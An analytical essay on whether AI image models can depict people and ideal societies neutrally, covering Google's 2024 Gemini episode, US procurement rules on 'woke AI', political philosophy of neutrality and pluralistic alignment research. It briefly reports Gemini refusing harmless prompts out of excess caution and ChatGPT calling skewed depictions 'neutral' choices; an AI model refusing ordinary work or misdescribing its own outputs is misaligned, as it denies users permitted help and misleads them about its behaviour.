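If pictures can shift how people judge one another, a company may want its image model to take no side on how people should live. In February 2024, Google had trouble with a more modest goal, which was to make its Gemini app show a range of people. Raghavan (2024) gives the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

Google had launched the feature, built on the image model Imagen 2, three weeks earlier. Because its users come from all over the world, Google tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players or a person walking a dog. A user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular culture or period, should have got exactly that.

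The tuning for variety made no exception for prompts that clearly called for particular people, which led to inaccurate historical pictures. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google apologised for both failures, switched off the generation of people in Gemini and promised extensive testing before switching it back on. Raghavan still defended the idea that a prompt for football players should produce a range of people.

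### What American agencies may buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It cites an unnamed "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. This fits the Gemini episode, but the order attributes the changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, whereas Google's Raghavan attributes them to tuning that failed to recognise exceptions.

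The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public.

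Both principles concern models that produce text. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) also covers image tools, but less strictly. This memo, M-26-04, from the director of the White House's budget office, tells agencies how to carry out the order. They must write both principles into new contracts for language models. When they buy tools that generate images or voices, they must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request from the seller. The memo also drops DEI as its example of an ideological dogma, although the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, had called DEI the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

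The exception for users lets a model draw "an ideal town without cars" for someone who asks for one, because the user has supplied the judgement. If the user asks only for "an ideal town" and a hidden prompt expansion adds the car-free street, the judgement came from the product. The order lets sellers deal with such cases by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results. A developer could therefore probably comply by publishing its instructions, which would tell users about the choice but wouldn't make it neutral.

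Agencies produced several versions of these rules in 2026. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, issued a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It applied both principles to every kind of AI system and left out the exception for users. Read literally, it might have stopped a contractor's image tool from drawing a partisan poster even when an official asked for one. The June redraft covered only language models that handle government data and no longer mentioned DEI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

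The final clause went further by dropping the ban on partisan or ideological judgements, and contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to keep factual answers accurate, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October and covers products in which a language model is a material feature. It could therefore apply to a chatbot that also makes pictures. A formal rulemaking will follow.

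Other agencies kept the original principles. In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a clause on "neutral default behavior". It bars default responses from promoting or disadvantaging any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. As worded, it covers every AI system supplied under the contract. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for applying both principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory.

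### Where the historical record runs out

The Founding Fathers were particular men, and painters recorded what many of them looked like. A picture that shows them as Asian women is a factual error, like a wrong date, so OpenAI can test for such errors separately from variety. Vikings are less clear-cut because "a Viking" could be any of a great many people, but archaeology and written records still limit what a picture can plausibly show. "The Pope" refers to one man at a time, but "a pope in 2150" doesn't refer to anyone yet.

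The citizens of an ideal city don't exist, and nobody is predicting that they will. No record could show that a picture of the city should have had a male baker instead of a female one, or a church instead of a mosque. The truth-seeking principle doesn't help, because it covers requests for facts or analysis, and someone who asks for an ideal city wants neither. Facts rule out some pictures but leave many very different ones possible. For example, wild kangaroos would be a mistake if the prompt puts the city in Norway, and a city that runs on solar power needs something to collect sunlight.

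A person who calls the people in a picture of an ideal city "inaccurate" must mean that they don't match some existing population, and would then need to say which one.

### Eight people in an ideal town

Suppose someone asks for a picture of eight people in "an ideal town" and gives no other details. Four standards for choosing whom to show have some claim to be neutral: the model's training images, the population of the user's country, the population of the world, and equal shares for every group.

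The table applies each standard to the eight people. Each group gets places in proportion to its share, and any remaining places go to the groups with the largest fractions left over. The American shares come from the 2020 census, where the figures for white, Black and Asian people exclude those who are also Hispanic. The world shares come from United Nations estimates for 2024. For the training images, the table uses the labels for LAION-400M and leaves out people whose race the labelling program couldn't determine.

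| Standard | Shares | Eight people |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | White people about four times as common as Black people, the next largest group | Roughly 5 white, 1 Black, 2 from all other groups |
| User's country (United States) | 57.8% white, 18.7% Hispanic, 12.1% Black, 5.9% Asian, 5.5% other or mixed | 5 white, 2 Hispanic, 1 Black |
| World population | 59% Asia, 19% Africa, 9% Europe, 8% Latin America, 5% Northern America, under 1% Oceania | 5 from Asia, 1 each from Africa, Europe and Latin America |
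| Equal shares of four American groups | 25% each | 2 white, 2 Hispanic, 2 Black, 2 Asian |
| Equal shares of six world regions | 16.7% each | 1 from each region, plus 1 more from any two |

The American town has no Asian residents, and the world town has nobody from the United States or Canada. Equal shares, seemingly the simplest standard, require someone to list the groups first. A list of four American groups leaves out people of mixed race. A list of six world regions gives Oceania at least one place in eight, more than twenty times its share of the world's people.

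Matching the training images still depends on the developer's decisions. The developer chose those images, and the result depends on whether one counts the whole collection or only the images with "town" in their captions. For many models, outsiders can't calculate the result because the training data are secret.

Population figures for the user's country are easier to look up, but using them is harder to defend. A user in Japan would usually get eight Japanese people, and a user in the United States would get the mix in the table, although both typed the same words and neither asked for a town in their own country. The system would have to guess where the user is, and it would be wrong for some travellers. Few real towns also have the same mix of people as their country as a whole.

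A standard also has to specify whether it applies to each picture or to many pictures together. If every picture uses the American row, Asian Americans never appear. If the model instead picks each of the eight people at random according to the census shares, the whole collection would match the census, but someone who makes only one picture would have about a 61% chance (0.941⁸) of seeing no Asian Americans.

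The standards agree on some things. All of them give four men and four women, since even the LAION labels (42% men and 35% women) round to an even split. The American and world figures also give the same ages: two people under 18, five aged 18 to 64, and one aged 65 or over. A town full of young men would fail every standard in the table, so doubt about which standard is right doesn't justify every default.

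A harder problem is deciding which facts about the present belong in an ideal. The World Health Organization estimates that about 16% of people have a significant disability, which would be about one of the eight people. Some people would want an ideal town to include and support disabled people, while others imagine a future in which medicine has cured many disabilities. Poverty is an easier case, because hardly anyone would insist that an ideal town match today's poverty rate. An auditor who copies today's mix of ages and races but not today's poverty rate is therefore judging what an ideal should keep.

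Auditors who adopt equal shares as their target seldom defend that choice. Smith and colleagues point out that a model can produce an even split and still serve a group badly. For example, the four women in the ideal town might all be pouring tea for the four men. Smith and colleagues want researchers to explain why they chose a target, what it sacrifices and how they handle uncertainty.

Their survey also describes "performance parity", the standard that a model should work equally well for every group. A user who asks for an ideal town in Ghana should therefore get as good a picture as one who asks for an ideal town in Sweden. This is much easier to defend as neutral than a standard for who appears by default, but it doesn't determine what the model should depict when the user names no place.

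### Neutral in effect, aim or justification

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state can be neutral between views of the good life, and they distinguish several meanings of neutrality.

Neutrality of effect requires that an action's consequences favour no such view over another. Few people defend it, and supporters of state neutrality usually mention it only to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that the American philosopher John Rawls considered it "undoubtedly impossible" because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ways of life flourish.

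A picture of the ideal town might show its eight people outside detached houses, with a church behind them. If the picture has any influence, it makes that life slightly more familiar. Replacing the church with a mosque, or removing it, would change the effect but wouldn't make the picture neutral. Refusing to draw the town would have an effect too, since the user might pick a stock photo instead. A developer would also need to know how each picture changes what viewers want, and no experiment has measured that for pictures of ideals.

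Neutrality of aim depends on intentions. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Rawls's version, in which the state must do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong. By this test, the street with the church is neutral if the developer didn't mean to promote churches or detached houses.

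That makes the test very easy to pass. A developer who never checks its model's defaults can't be said to intend them, however lopsided they are. Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions. The executive order has the same weakness, because it bans judgements that developers "intentionally" encode. It also defines DEI to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". An official could therefore treat deliberate variety in the ideal town as ideological, but would struggle to object to a skew that nobody planned. The Department of Energy's clause is stricter on this point, since it covers default responses that favour a viewpoint, whatever the developer intended.

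Neutrality of justification concerns the reasons for a choice, so a developer may use any default it can defend without claiming that one contested way of life is better than another. The encyclopedia's notes credit the philosopher Joseph Raz with distinguishing this idea, which keeps ideals out of political justification, from the idea that the state should not take sides.

Here, the same picture can pass or fail depending on the developer's reason for showing it. Apartment blocks fail if the developer shows them because it thinks raising children in suburbs is selfish, but pass if it shows them because its tests found that users in most countries recognise them as homes. Raghavan's reason for varying the football players, that Gemini should work well for users all over the world, also passes. Critics could reply that this wasn't Google's real reason, or that the product didn't serve those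 users well. Either objection is easier to argue about than whether a picture is neutral in itself, but only if the developer publishes its reasons.

This test also has a gap, because the rule "We show what most users like" favours no way of life in principle, but in practice it leads to nearly every picture showing the majority's way of life.

### Should anyone want neutrality?

Perfectionists in political philosophy reject the goal of neutrality. They hold that some ways of living really are better than others and that the state may help people live well. In *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Wall, a former doctoral student of Raz, describes how Raz combined this view with liberalism, which is traditionally associated with a neutral state. Wall has also argued that defenders of neutrality dismiss neutrality of effect too quickly.

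Perfectionists are right that a model would be useless if it treated clean water and open sewers as equally suitable for an ideal town, since the user asked for something good. This is compatible with the kind of neutrality the debate usually requires, which applies only to contested views. People disagree about cars, religion, family life and work, but not about whether a town should have sanitation. On the contested subjects, a perfectionist developer would have to explain both which town is best and why an AI company should decide.

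One well-known argument for state neutrality doesn't transfer well to image models. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* describes the philosopher Gerald Gaus's version, which holds that political power always involves coercion and that coercing people requires a moral justification that respects them as persons. The paper replies that a moderate perfectionist state uses an indirect form of coercion that it can justify. But a default picture coerces nobody, since the user can ignore it or write another prompt. The worry about companies is instead that a few of them supply the most widely used models, and users can't vote them out.

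Fisher and colleagues think the philosophical arguments about neutrality apply to AI developers as well as states, and conclude that complete political neutrality is impossible. Moderate views are a political position too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Doing nothing tends to favour whoever is already stronger. Even a plain fact can look like an endorsement. For example, a chatbot asked how much the government should spend on schools can seem to endorse the current figure just by giving it. A picture that copies today's population can also look like an endorsement when the user asked for an ideal.

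They don't recommend giving up. They borrow Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. These were designed for language models, but several have clear equivalents for the ideal town:

| Technique | Equivalent for "an ideal town" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No picture | The user gets nothing |
| Avoidance | A distant view with no people | It still shows buildings and a landscape |
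| Uniform neutrality | The same range of towns for every user | Some users will rarely see a town like theirs |
| Reflective neutrality | A town that matches the user's own views | It may reinforce what the user already thinks |
| Transparency | A note that describes the model's known defaults | The picture itself stays the same |

Two of these techniques, uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality, conflict. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), meaning that the model's output for a prompt x should stay roughly the same whether the model has one set of information about the user (K) or another (L). Reflective neutrality instead gives each user a model that shares that user's leanings. A developer who promises "neutrality" therefore can't adopt both. The standard based on the user's country violates uniform neutrality by design. The remaining techniques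 include showing several reasonable views, a form of pluralism.

Fisher and colleagues tested some of the techniques on language models. *Embracing Contradiction* reports that the tests covered nine models and 7,314 political queries, and that refusal scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test on pictures of ideals.

### The case for a plain default

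The best argument for aiming at neutrality anyway is that a developer with hundreds of millions of users has no mandate to promote car-free cities or traditional families, even if its staff are right about them. People who disagree about how to live still have to share the same tools, and they have good reason to distrust one that nudges them towards somebody else's politics.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that because people hold very different moral beliefs, the task for AI in general is to find fair principles they could all endorse on reflection, rather than the one true morality. One method he considered is Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold in society. Someone who didn't know which country or group they belonged to would probably reject a default that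 always left some groups out of the ideal town. But they could accept several of the mixes in the first table, so the method doesn't identify a single default.

A second reason for a plain, stable default is predictability. A designer who asks for a family at a picnic needs to know roughly what will come back, and a model that adds a political message or an unexpected historical twist wastes the designer's time. Gemini's mistakes in 2024 were partly of this kind, because users who gave clear instructions got something else. A plain default serves the user's purpose and lets the user decide whether to add a message.

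Both reasons count against hidden agendas and surprises, but they don't show that the most common picture is neutral. If a model draws a suburb with detached houses every time, its output is predictable, but it still promotes one way of living. The developer chose the training images, tuned the model and decided to release it with that default. Perhaps the developer is less to blame if it didn't intend the suburb, but it is also making a decision if it keeps the pattern after an audit has revealed it.

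A test by the writer Kieran Snyder shows how easily the word "neutral" can hide such a decision. Snyder, who is white, asked ChatGPT to use everything it knew about her to draw her at work, and it drew a Black woman. After she posted the picture on LinkedIn, more than 1,500 people sent her their own. For *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, she kept those that came from ChatGPT's new image generator and included its explanation of its assumptions.

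Black women, nearly all in their thirties, appeared in 43% of the pictures, although only about 5% of the people who sent them matched that description. Four types of person made up 83% of the pictures: a happy Black woman with a laptop, a white woman who loves cats, and two versions of a white man in tech. About 20% of the senders were Asian, but only about 15 of the 1,125 pictures showed an East or South Asian person.

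Many women got pictures of men, and several Black, Asian and Latino people got pictures of white people. When they asked why, ChatGPT often described these choices as neutral. It called one male figure "a neutral, generalized choice based on available references" and explained the white skin in another picture as "a neutral guess based on common defaults". Snyder found words such as "neutral", "generic" and "typical" throughout the explanations of pictures of white men with brown hair.

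The percentages are a poor estimate of ChatGPT's defaults. People chose whether to take part, and those with surprising pictures had more reason to respond. Snyder's post may also have attracted others who had received the same woman with a laptop. The prompt relied on what ChatGPT knew about each person, so the results don't show what it draws for an unspecified worker. Snyder suggests that the many Black women were an attempt to cover up bias in the underlying data, but her test can't establish that. She also didn't report how many explanations used the word "neutral".

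The explanations show what the chatbot tells users, but not how the system made the pictures. The most common figure in Snyder's collection was a Black woman, yet the chatbot talked about neutrality mostly in connection with white men. So "neutral" didn't just mean "most common" in these conversations.

Snyder's participants could see that the pictures were wrong because they knew what they themselves looked like. A user who asks for an ideal town has nothing similar to compare the picture with. If the model draws eight white people outside detached houses and the chatbot calls that a neutral choice, the user can only ask what reason the developer had for it.

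## Can a model show many good futures instead of one?

A developer who can't find one neutral picture of an ideal society could have the model return several different ones. This pluralist answer spares the developer from deciding which reasonable ideal is best, but the developer must still decide which ideals to include and how often each should appear.

### Three forms of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways for a model to be pluralist. They focus on language models but say the definitions also cover images.

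An Overton-pluralist model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or a significant share of people agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A steerably pluralist model faithfully adopts any perspective it is asked to adopt. A distributionally pluralist model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

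| Form | Result for "an ideal society" | What someone must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | A set with one picture per reasonable vision, such as a dense car-free city, a religious farming village and a suburb of family homes | Which visions are reasonable |
| Steerable | A picture that fits the perspective the user names, such as an anarchist's ideal society | Which perspectives users may name |
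| Distributional | One picture, chosen at random in proportion to how many people hold each vision | Whose views to count |

A chatbot can be Overton-pluralist in a single reply by describing several visions in turn. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small language model to do this. A single picture that combined several visions, such as a city that is half suburb and half farming village, would probably be nobody's ideal, so an image model needs to produce a set of pictures instead.

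For distributional pluralism, the target is

P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x)

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and P_H is the share of people who would give it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that P_H is itself an estimate from a sample of people. For "an ideal society", a developer would have to run the survey first.

Standard tuning may also push models away from this target. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of language models' and people's answers to opinion questions, where 0 means the two match. For Google's Gemma model, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 before tuning to 0.52 after. The distance also grew for the other models they tested on these questions, though only slightly for some.

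### Eight chances are not eight visions

Suppose a model draws a particular vision of the ideal society 10% of the time. A user who gets one image has a 10% chance of seeing it. For k independent images and a vision with share q, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, give the chance of seeing it at least once as

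1 − (1 − q)^k

With eight images, this is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The user would need 29 images for a 95% chance.

Making the visions equally common doesn't ensure that a set of images will show all of them. If a model produces each of eight visions with equal probability, a set of eight independent images contains just over five of them on average, and only about one set in 400 contains all eight.

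A model can produce variety across users without giving any one user a varied set. Suppose a million people each get one image, and 10% of the images show a particular vision of a good future. An audit that pooled the images would find that vision properly represented, although about 900,000 people never saw it. The pooled mix affects what the public sees if people publish their images, but each person can choose only from the images in their own set.

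In a planned set, a language model writes eight prompts, one for each vision, and the image model draws them all, so chance doesn't decide which visions appear. But if every set includes a vision that only 1% of people hold, that vision makes up an eighth of all the pictures. Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton and distributional pluralism can conflict in this way, and that giving every view equal space can create a false balance. One remedy they suggest is to state how much support each answer has, which a caption under each picture could do.

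Commercial services can already produce sets of this size. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reports that paying users can get up to eight images from one prompt by turning on the system's "thinking" mode. But OpenAI designed the feature to keep characters, objects and style consistent across the set, for uses such as manga pages, while a set of contrasting visions would need pictures that differ in what they show.

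Showing several futures would cost little. At the developer prices The Decoder lists, a rough square image costs 0.6 cents and a high-quality one 21 cents. A service could draw rough versions of eight futures for about 5 cents, then render only the one the user picks in high quality.

### Different faces at the same desk

The pictures in a set can differ in one respect and be the same in all others. For *T-DIG* (2026), Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues showed people images of "people sitting at a table with laptops and books" and asked what they would like to vary. One person wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted people doing different things, and a third wanted different ethnicities.

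Their system lets the user describe the desired variation in ordinary words. A language model then writes a set of prompts that differ in that respect, and an unmodified image model draws them. The team trained the language model by rewarding variety of the requested kind and penalising pictures that strayed from the original prompt. They measured variety with the Vendi score V, which resembles the effective number of scenes but uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed categories. For a set of K images, they rescaled it as

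D = (V − 1) / (K − 1)

so that 0 means the images are all alike in the requested respect and 1 means they are all different.

Across four open image models, the system's sets varied in the requested way 2.3 times as much as independent images on average, and the match to the original prompt fell by less than 2%. The system was trained on the same measure of variety, so it could have learned to exploit the measure's quirks. Human judgements are better evidence, and raters found its sets more varied in the requested way than those of each competing method in 64% to 96% of comparisons. The method also worked with OpenAI's closed GPT Image 2. This is good evidence that planning a set works, provided somebody says what should vary.

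Onoda and colleagues instead trained the image model itself to cover a fixed list of categories. Their training score for a set of k images is

G = Σ_d max_i r_d(x_i)

where r_d(x_i) measures how clearly image i shows category d. Only the best example of each category counts, so another picture of a common category adds little, while the first picture of a missing one adds a lot. In a simulation with nine categories, training raised the share of the rarest from 1% to 11%. Its chance of appearing in a set of eight would rise from about 8% to 61%.

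For pictures of people, though, their categories were five perceived races and two perceived genders. A model could show all ten combinations and still place every person at the same office desk. This worry is realistic because De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found that image models depict values through a narrow set of recurring people, actions and settings. Someone who asked for eight ideal societies could likewise get eight images that vary the ethnic mix but repeat the same glass towers.

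A pluralist can reply that a set of images should instead vary how people live. With T-DIG, a user could ask for differences in "how people share work and care". Onoda and colleagues' method would need a program that scores each way of life reliably, which is harder than scoring apparent race or gender. Neither team designed its method for ideal societies, so someone would still have to test whether the pictures differ in more than scenery.

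### Who decides which visions count?

Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the reasonable answers by surveying people, grouping similar responses, and then polling people on which groups are reasonable. The developer would set a minimum level of support. A 5% minimum would exclude a vision that 4% of adults hold, even though that is two million people in a country with 50 million adults. The result also depends on who is polled, since a vision might pass easily in one country and fail in a worldwide poll.

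The choice of judges can also change the result. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied this with DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts and their images from a public challenge to make image models produce unsafe pictures. Of these, 450 involved bias, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent. The 637 raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Between 20 and 30 people rated each picture with its prompt, on a five-point scale, for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

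Agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the team favoured pictures on which trained safety raters had already disagreed. The average differences between groups were small. When a Black rater and a white rater judge the same picture, the chance that the Black rater finds it more harmful is 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it is 0.55. The gaps narrowed when people estimated the harm to others.

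Small average differences can still change decisions. The researchers simulated safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias cases that the other panel would have passed. The trained safety raters and two automatic filters also missed many bias cases that the full pool of raters caught.

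DIVE measures harm in deliberately provocative pictures, so it can't show which ideals people hold. But a panel that decides which visions are reasonable would have a similar problem if its members were too alike, because it might approve a picture that other people have good reason to object to.

In Montreal, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking the public what a good shared place looks like. For *LIVS*, they worked with 30 community organisations for two years and reduced 634 ideas about public space to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen participants then compared pairs of generated images of streets, parks and squares, and the researchers used these comparisons to tune Stable Diffusion XL.

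In about 2,100 new judgements, participants preferred the tuned model 700 times and the original 300 times. They had no preference in the other 1,100. The tuned model drew clearer paths and more seating, but didn't reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages.

The training method needed a single winner for each pair of images. If someone preferred the left image for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the left image won and training discarded the judgement about inclusivity. Thirty organisations had helped to define what mattered, but the result was one model with a single set of combined preferences. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) warns that preference training in general can merge differing preferences in this way.

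One alternative is what Sorensen and colleagues call a jury, which keeps each judge's score separate until an explicit rule combines them. They give a family of rules:

w = ((1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here u_i is the score from judge i, n is the number of judges, and α sets how much weight the least satisfied judges get. Suppose three judges give one set of pictures 9, 9 and 1, and another set 6, 6 and 6. With α at 0, the rule is a plain average, and the first set wins 6.3 to 6. With α at 2, the second set wins 6 to about 2.5. The judges' scores are the same in both cases, so the choice of α decides which set wins. Using the rule also means assuming that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

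*Negotiative Alignment* (2025) proposes bargaining between groups instead of a fixed average, with each group's weight changing as conflicts emerge. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), proposes that cities keep a register of values and a log of disagreements, and give residents a way to challenge decisions. It also reports that structured discussion brought residents' views of streets closer on some criteria, but other disagreements remained.

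Even with these approaches, the developer still chooses which futures to show. The pluralist's best reply is that a single default is also a choice, usually made without any list or procedure. If a developer publishes its eight visions and explains how it chose them, critics can at least identify what is missing.

### Asking the people in the picture

A model can include a vision of the future and still depict it badly. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that people from a culture should help decide what makes a picture of it good. They borrow the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that someone closed one eye, while a thick one explains that the person was signalling to a friend.

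The researchers worked with 37 people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India. Participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, judged the images individually and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. Their comments covered five questions: whether objects were correct, whether something expected was missing, whether details belonged to their own community rather than a neighbouring one, whether the parts of the scene fitted together, and what the picture implied.

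A simple checklist suits only the question about correct objects. Sri Lanka has one Lotus Tower, so a picture of it is right or wrong. But a Pakistani participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, where women go to protest, because they looked as if they had come for a picnic. That picture would have counted as a success on a checklist that only counted women in public life.

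A participant from Kashmir said that what passes for diversity in the First World "might actually be monotony in my area". Muslims are the majority there, so a picture of a woman in a hijab shows what is usual. The participant also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions. A set of images meant to look diverse to an American could therefore look uniform to the people it depicts.

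People from the same country disagreed too. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional clothes because they reflected the culture better than pictures of a small minority would. Another replied that all the pictures showed the same culture and that one of the four could show a woman from "a modern society", which was in effect a request for a planned set.

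Thick evaluation is slow and needs local partners, and Qadri and colleagues don't claim their findings apply elsewhere. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports an attempt to automate part of the evaluation. The researchers trained a separate scoring program for each of three disability communities: blind and low-vision people in Kenya, people with dwarfism in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States.

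Each community first worked through a non-profit organisation to assemble 400 real photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. The Kenyan organisation for blind people held a workshop with 16 people, visited schools and consulted more than 50 members. Its lead wanted pictures of blind students using their equipment properly, learning beside sighted classmates and doing varied activities. These preferences were partly about the future, because the community hoped to counter the belief that educating blind children is pointless.

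The researchers took 100 descriptions from each collection and planned to generate three images from each, using three different models. The community's lead rated each image from 1 to 5, and the researchers tuned a small model, Phi-4-Multimodal, to predict the ratings. They then tested the tuned model on new images from 40 prompts they had written per community.

The table shows how closely each scorer's ranking of these new images matched the lead's, measured by Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. LLaVAScore, a program that rates how well images match their prompts, was the strongest standard measure overall.

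| Community | Community scorer | LLaVAScore | Phi-4 without tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| People with dwarfism, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| People with dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.50 means the scorer and the lead agreed on which of two images was better about three times in four. The community scorers clearly beat the untuned model. Their advantage over LLaVAScore was consistent but not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

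The scorers did better as filters. The untuned model let through 95% to 100% of the images that the leads had given low ratings, while the community scorers let through 20% to 50%. The community scorers kept 69% to 90% of the images that the leads had given high ratings.

Each scorer learned from one person. The researchers defend this by noting that the leads had spent months building agreement in their communities. But when the lead for blind people in Kenya rated some images again six months later, the new ratings agreed only moderately with the earlier ones (weighted kappa 0.54). The researchers had also removed offensive images before the leads saw them, so the scorers may not recognise such images.

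The researchers say diversity needs its own measure. A filter that keeps whatever one lead likes could make the remaining pictures more alike. In a planned set, a scorer would be more useful for checking each picture against the standards of the people it shows, such as the blind students in one and the farming village in another.

### Do group labels create new stereotypes?

A simpler method is to ask a language model to describe "an ideal society as a South Asian woman would imagine it" and give the description to an image model. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels like this can hide differences among the people they describe. Prompt expansion already does this with countries, for example by adding snow and pines to prompts about Finland.

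DIVE offers a rough test of how much a group label helps a model predict that group's ratings. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small version of Gemma to rate the pictures for harm, with and without instructions to answer as a member of a particular group. The correlation with that group's ratings was about 0.02 without the label and about 0.23 with it, and adding examples hardly changed the second figure. The predictions were still poor, though a larger model might do better. The comparison also doesn't show whether the right label works better than a wrong one, so the model may not have learned anything specific about each group.

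*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues that a model can respond to the label for a perspective without representing that perspective faithfully. An image model might respond by adding a sari or a mosque to an otherwise unchanged city.

The pluralist can avoid most of this by describing what each vision contains. "A town where neighbours share childcare and tools" doesn't require anyone to guess which ethnic group would want it, and people from any group can recognise it as theirs. When a vision belongs to a particular community, members can write the description themselves, as the disability organisations did, although one lead's description still won't be every member's ideal.

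### Visions that deny others equal standing

Some people's ideal society is one where another group has fewer rights or doesn't exist. A distributionally pluralist model would depict that society in proportion to how many people want it. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that matching a population can reproduce harmful views, and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers before matching. Their definition of "reasonable" allows further restrictions, such as safety rules, because popularity alone would let in any view with enough supporters.

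A pluralist has a principled reason to leave visions such as a racially segregated city out of a default set. The case for showing several ideals is that people who disagree about how to live all deserve consideration, and a segregated city denies that consideration to some of them. Excluding it means the set isn't neutral between all visions. Sorensen and colleagues accept that pluralism may never be completely neutral, but say it can still be fairer than a single answer.

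Ways of life with unequal roles are harder cases because people may choose them freely. Many people admire monasteries, where members obey a superior, or families in which the father earns and the mother stays at home. A rule against every visible inequality would leave only egalitarian ideals, which would defeat much of the purpose of pluralism. A more defensible rule would exclude pictures that present a group's subjection or exclusion as part of what makes the society good, such as a picture of a park with a sign barring one race.

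Even this rule is hard to apply to pictures. A village where every woman covers her hair could be a free religious community or a place that punishes women who don't. A street where everyone is white could be in an ordinary Finnish village or in somebody's ethnically cleansed ideal. The prompt or a caption can clarify which is meant, so the developer has to review the written descriptions of its visions as well as the images. It also has to review the set as a whole, because one village of white people is unremarkable, but if all eight images showed only white people, everyone else would be missing from every good future.

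## How far should users decide what is shown?

A developer that offers eight visions of a good society still chooses which eight to offer. It could instead leave the choice to each user. Someone who wants a farming village would ask for one, and the developer would not have to decide whether villages are better than cities.

User steering takes several forms, and in some of them the user decides very little:

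| Form | Who does the work | Who sees that someone made a choice |
|---|---|---|
| A fuller prompt, such as "three generations of a happy family in a Lagos flat" | The user, every time | The user |
| A declared target mix, such as equal shares of six skin tones | The user picks the target, and software divides the images to match | The user and anyone with access to the saved target |
| Stored preferences | The user once, or software that draws on past chats | The user, if they remember the setting or know about the stored details |
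| Output fitted to the user's location | The service | Perhaps only the developer |
| A clarifying question before drawing | The service asks and the user answers | The user, but only for details the service asks about |

Someone who sees an AI-generated picture on a poster usually can't tell what its maker asked for. OpenAI's April 2026 system card describes metadata and an invisible watermark that help trace an image to the company's tools, but it mentions no record of the prompt or settings. A viewer might learn that AI made a picture of a happy street, but not that the user asked for no old people in it.

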